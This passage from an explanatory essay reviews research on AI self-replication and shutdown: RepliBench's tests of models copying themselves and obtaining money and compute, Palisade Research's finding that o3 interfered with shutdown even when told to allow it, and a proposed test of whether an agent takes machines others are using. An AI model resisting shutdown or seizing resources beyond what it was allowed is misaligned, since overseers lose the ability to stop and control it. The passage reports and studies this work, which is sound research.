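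*RepliBench*, by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025), tested the abilities an AI would need to copy itself and keep running, including obtaining money and computing power. It consisted of 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine when the researchers used the hardest versions of the tasks. The researchers told the models to do these tasks, so the results don't show whether the models would choose to do them.

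Palisade Research (2025) tested inclination more directly by giving models a series of simple math problems and telling them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in seven when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that this instruction conflicted with the one to finish the problems. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. Most likely, o3 interfered because it gave too much priority to finishing its task, not because it wanted to survive. That is reassuring about o3's motives, but the AI in the thought experiment also resists interruption only because it has a problem to finish.

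None of these experiments varied the penalty for using more computing, which determines how much a rational agent uses. A more direct test would give an agent a hard problem and a supply of extra machines, deduct a known number of points for each machine it used, and reduce the deduction from run to run. An agent with a sensible budget would use a little more computing each time. When the deduction reached zero, researchers could check whether the agent still stopped adding machines, and whether it asked anyone before taking machines that other people were using.
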